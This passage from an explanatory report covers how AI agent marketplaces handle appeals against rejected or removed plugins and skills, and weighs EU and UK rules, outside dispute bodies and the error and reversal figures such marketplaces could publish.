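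Keeping a listing up during an appeal protects innocent developers but also benefits guilty ones. Suppose appeals take five days and the marketplace correctly grants 10 of every 100. If it leaves all 100 listings up, the 10 innocent developers avoid a combined 50 days offline, while the other 90 listings break the rules for another 450 days. The policy is worthwhile only if a day offline harms an innocent developer more than nine times as much as a day of violation harms everyone else. That could be true of a prohibited link but not of malware, where five more days online would also give every attacker a reason to appeal.

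Between these extremes, the marketplace can use one of the milder restrictions described earlier, such as switching off just the disputed tool.

### Fixing and appealing at the same time

OpenAI freezes automatic tool updates during an appeal, which pushes some developers to edit harmless features instead of appealing. The marketplace can remove most of the need for a freeze by storing a copy of the disputed version. The reviewer judges the appeal from that copy, and the corrected version goes through review like any other update. If the appeal succeeds, the developer may restore the feature, and the marketplace deletes the violation from their record. The drawback is extra work, since some appeals will concern features that nobody uses anymore, but each successful appeal can still reveal a fault that affects other developers.

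### What a reversal should change

Suppose the scanner made the same mistake about date filters in 60 updates, and three developers appealed. If the marketplace corrects only those three updates, the other 57 lose a harmless feature because their developers trusted the scanner or had no time to argue. After a reversal, the marketplace should search for findings with the same rule, the same scanner version and similar evidence. It can reverse identical findings at once and have a person check the rest. It should also undo any publisher-wide holds that the mistaken findings caused and correct any outside databases it sent them to.

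Attackers will read about reversals too. If every field called updated_since became exempt from scanning, someone would soon use that name for a field that edits notes. The correction should therefore undo the mistaken inference and leave the other checks in place.

Reviewers should search for similar cases after a successful appeal only if the original decision was a mistake. When a developer wins by removing a prohibited link, for example, the rule and the scanner were both right. Reviewers should therefore record whether they granted each appeal because of a mistake, new information, a fix or leniency.

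### Floods of bad-faith appeals

An AI model can write a thousand plausible appeals in an afternoon, and a person has to read them. If a marketplace receives 2,000 appeals a month and each takes 20 minutes, it needs about four full-time reviewers. If spammers file three-quarters of those appeals, honest developers wait about four times as long as they otherwise would.

Refundable deposits would discourage many spammers. If the deposit is $20 and a listing is worth $1,000 to its developer, a spammer with a 1% chance of winning an appeal expects to gain $10 and lose almost $20. An honest developer with a 60% chance expects to gain $600 and lose $8. But deposits would also deter hobbyists who earn nothing from a skill, and EU law requires covered platforms to hear complaints free of charge.

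To reduce the load by milder means, the marketplace can accept only one appeal per decision, limit how many a new account may have open at once, and group appeals with nearly identical text. A short form can also help, as the experiment on r/pics showed.

Punishing people for bad appeals is riskier. By Maynard's tally in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, very large platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them while handling about seven million complaints. Many of those complaints may have been junk, but YouTube both made the original decisions and judged which objections to them were unfounded. A developer who has lost two honest appeals might hesitate to file a third. Penalties should therefore require clear evidence of abuse, such as forged documents or mass submissions, and a lost appeal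 shouldn't count as evidence.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires parts of this procedure:

| Article | Who has to comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Services that store users' material | Give a statement of reasons covering the restriction, the facts, the rule, any automation and ways to object |
| 20 | Online platforms, except small companies | Hear complaints free of charge for at least six months, and not decide them by automated means alone |
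| 21 | The same | Cooperate in good faith with a certified outside body |
| 23 | The same | Suspend, after a warning, people who often file clearly unfounded complaints |
| 15 and 24 | Mostly larger services | Report on decisions, complaints and the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |

Small companies still have to give reasons. A company counts as small here if it has fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million.

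A platform must give its reasons by the time the restriction begins. It can remove malware without warning, but it can't wait weeks to explain. The explanation must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, so a platform can omit a scanner's threshold but can hardly send just the word "Rejected". Deceptive commercial material posted in large volumes is exempt, so a marketplace wouldn't have to send a separate explanation to each account in a spam campaign. OpenAI says generally that it "may" give reasons, but in the EU it must do so wherever the article applies.

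It is less clear whether developers have these rights when a marketplace rejects a product before publication. In its EU report, Apple says that review before publication happens before an app becomes subject to any content moderation decision, and its table of measures lists removed apps but no rejected ones. Yet the same report counts customer reviews that Apple blocked before publication. If Apple's view of apps is right, the act doesn't cover rejection before publication, which is the decision that developers on OpenAI's forum complain about most.

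Companies also comply unevenly. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), says its 2025 investigations focused mainly on poor systems for reporting illegal content, giving reasons and handling complaints.

Published information on error rates is also limited. In its report for 2024, OpenAI says it may remove custom GPTs from its store automatically. It gives no error rate in the section on accuracy and error, but reports that a new moderation model improved by 42% on an internal test, using a measure that summarizes how well a classifier balances missed violations against false alarms. Nobody can convert this into a number of mistakes without the starting score, because a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 and a rise from 0.65 to 0.92 are both improvements of 42%. OpenAI adds that people periodically check the system's output, so it probably has the data to estimate an error rate.

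### Which agent marketplaces the act covers

ChatGPT's size has brought it under the act's strictest rules, but that does little for plugin developers. The European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* on August 31, 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing risks to minors and elections. But the rights to complain and to go to an outside body belong to users of online platforms, a separate category. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that it remains open whether even the ordinary chat function will come under the stricter rules.

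For a developer, the important issue is whether the directory is an online platform, meaning a service that stores material at someone's request and makes it available to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that public custom GPTs meet this definition. Builders upload instructions and files, OpenAI stores them, and any registered user can find the result.

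The same argument seems to work for plugins. Apple reviews apps before publication, as OpenAI does with plugins, and still reports as a platform. OpenAI also stores and publishes the listing and the tool definitions, even though the program behind a connector stays on the developer's server. A plugin directory is therefore probably a platform, though a regulator or court could disagree.

The companies' own reports don't settle the matter. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the catalog of custom GPTs among the services it covers, but not apps or plugins. Outside developers had barely begun to submit apps in 2025, so the report for 2026 will be more informative. Anthropic writes that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the act, but its overview doesn't mention the connector directory.

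ClawHub stores skills and offers them to everyone, so it fits the definition more easily. Its duty to hear complaints depends on its operator's size. Marketplaces that mostly link to skills on GitHub are harder to classify because they may not store the skills.

### The platform-to-business regulation and its possible repeal

An older EU law, the platform-to-business regulation of 2019, protects businesses that reach consumers through online services, including app stores. A service that restricts a business must state the specific facts and grounds for its decision. It must generally give 30 days' notice before ending its service to that business entirely, with exceptions such as for repeated violations. Larger services must also run a free complaints system. The complaints Apple reports under this law concern restricted apps and terminated accounts, not first-time rejections.

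The regulation suits some agent marketplaces poorly. It seems to protect a company that offers its customers a plugin, but a hobbyist who shares a free skill may not count as a business, and a plugin made only for companies doesn't reach consumers.

A proposed package to simplify EU digital law would repeal the regulation, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* notes that the package describes its repeals as consolidation rather than a loss of protection. But the Digital Services Act has no equivalent of the 30 days' notice. The repeal also poses a difficulty for the Digital Markets Act, which relies on the regulation's definitions, as Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*.

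Negotiators were still working on the package on October 7, 2026, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an AI-written legislative tracker. Under the proposal, provisions that other laws refer to would survive until lawmakers amend those laws, or until the end of 2032 at the latest. Until a repeal takes effect, the whole regulation applies.

### App store rules in Britain and elsewhere

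Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has relied on commitments from Apple and Google. *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (CMA, 2026) describes these commitments, which include reviewing apps fairly, objectively and transparently, not discriminating against apps that compete with their own, setting clear expectations about review times and explaining rejections clearly. The CMA says both companies also promised not to use data about outside apps unfairly, for example to develop their own. The final commitments appeared on April 1, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records that the CMA decided not to prioritize formal requirements in these areas.

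These commitments cover Apple's and Google's app stores but not directories inside AI assistants. OpenAI therefore benefits from them when it submits the ChatGPT app to Apple, but a developer who submits a plugin to OpenAI does not.

The EU's Digital Markets Act likewise requires fair conditions of access to the app stores of companies it classes as gatekeepers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could eventually become subject to this law as a search engine, but that would not make its plugin directory an app store. South Korea's telecommunications law regulates review more directly by barring app market operators from unfairly delaying reviews or deleting apps. It covers mobile software, so whether it applies to plugins is also uncertain.

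| Marketplace | Digital Services Act: reasons and complaints | Platform-to-business regulation | UK commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Covered, though Apple excludes rejections | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's custom GPTs | OpenAI includes them in its reports | Unsettled | Not covered |
| OpenAI's plugins | Probably covered | Unsettled | Not covered |
| Anthropic's connectors | Probably covered | Unsettled | Not covered |
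| ClawHub | Reasons probably required, complaints only if the operator is large enough | Unlikely to protect hobbyists | Not covered |

### What outside dispute bodies have decided

The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine certified bodies, and Ireland has since certified another, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026). Users pay little or nothing. The platform pays the fees if it loses, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

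None of the nine lists AI marketplaces as its specialty. A developer could try one with a broad scope, such as the Central European Appeals Hub, which handles breaches of online platforms' terms and works in English, Czech and Slovak. Few developers seem to use this route even against app stores. Apple recorded one outside dispute about the App Store in the first half of 2025.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from social media. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and took 65 days on average to decide:

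| What the user disputed | Decisions | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overruled in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove content | Over 3,200 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The number of decisions in the last row is an estimate from the centre's other totals. In nearly all the remaining cases, the platform sent nothing useful and the centre decided for the user by default. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile.

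These defaults show that platforms failed to cooperate, not that the suspensions were wrong.

The other bodies' figures need the same caution. User Rights decided against the platform in 84.4% of its concluded cases. But Eder and colleagues report that, of its cases about restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights decided 66% because information was missing, nearly always in the user's favor. When User Rights carried out a full legal review, the platform lost 72.1% of the time. Maynard counts 7,770 outside disputes about very large platforms that were decided in the second half of 2025, 85.5% of them against the platform. That total probably includes many defaults too.

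A user who wins a dispute may still get no remedy. The final result matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms over 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

As the second row of the table shows, users who disputed a platform's refusal to act on a report won more often than people whose posts had been removed. For scams that platforms had left up, the centre sided with the user in 36 of 45 cases. A marketplace that accepts appeals only from developers will miss cases where someone correctly reported a malicious skill and the marketplace didn't act.

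An outside body that takes 65 days is too slow for a held update, but it could be useful after a permanent removal or a ban. It would need the files and people who can read code. A marketplace should therefore store the version it judged and the evidence for as long as the developer can object.

### Figures a marketplace should publish

A marketplace should break down its reversals by reason. In Maynard's tally, very large platforms reversed 39% of the internal complaints whose outcome they disclosed, while the shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5%. Maynard treats the reversal rate as the closest thing to a self-graded error rate, but SHEIN's figure could equally mean that many sellers corrected a product page and had it restored. Most of the successful developers in the small set of reversals that Apple explained had likewise made corrections.

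The unit matters too. OpenAI's EU report counts two actions against the same item as two, and it files warnings under suspensions. A marketplace should count each decision about a listing once, link it to any appeal, and report safety rules separately from commercial ones. The following figures would then be comparable from one year to the next:

| Figure | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections and removals | Those that a random audit found broke no rule | All rejections and removals audited |
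| Missed violations | Approved listings that a random audit found broke a rule | All approvals audited |
| Scanner precision | Flags that reviewers confirmed | All flags reviewed, chosen at random |
| Appeal rate | Decisions that developers appealed | All decisions open to appeal |
| Corrected mistakes | Appeals granted because the first decision was wrong | All appeals decided |
| Other reversals | Appeals granted after a fix, new information, leniency or a missed deadline | All appeals decided |
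| Late decisions | Appeals still open after the promised deadline | All appeals whose deadline has passed |
| Outside rulings | Rulings against the marketplace after a full review, with defaults listed separately | All outside disputes fully reviewed |
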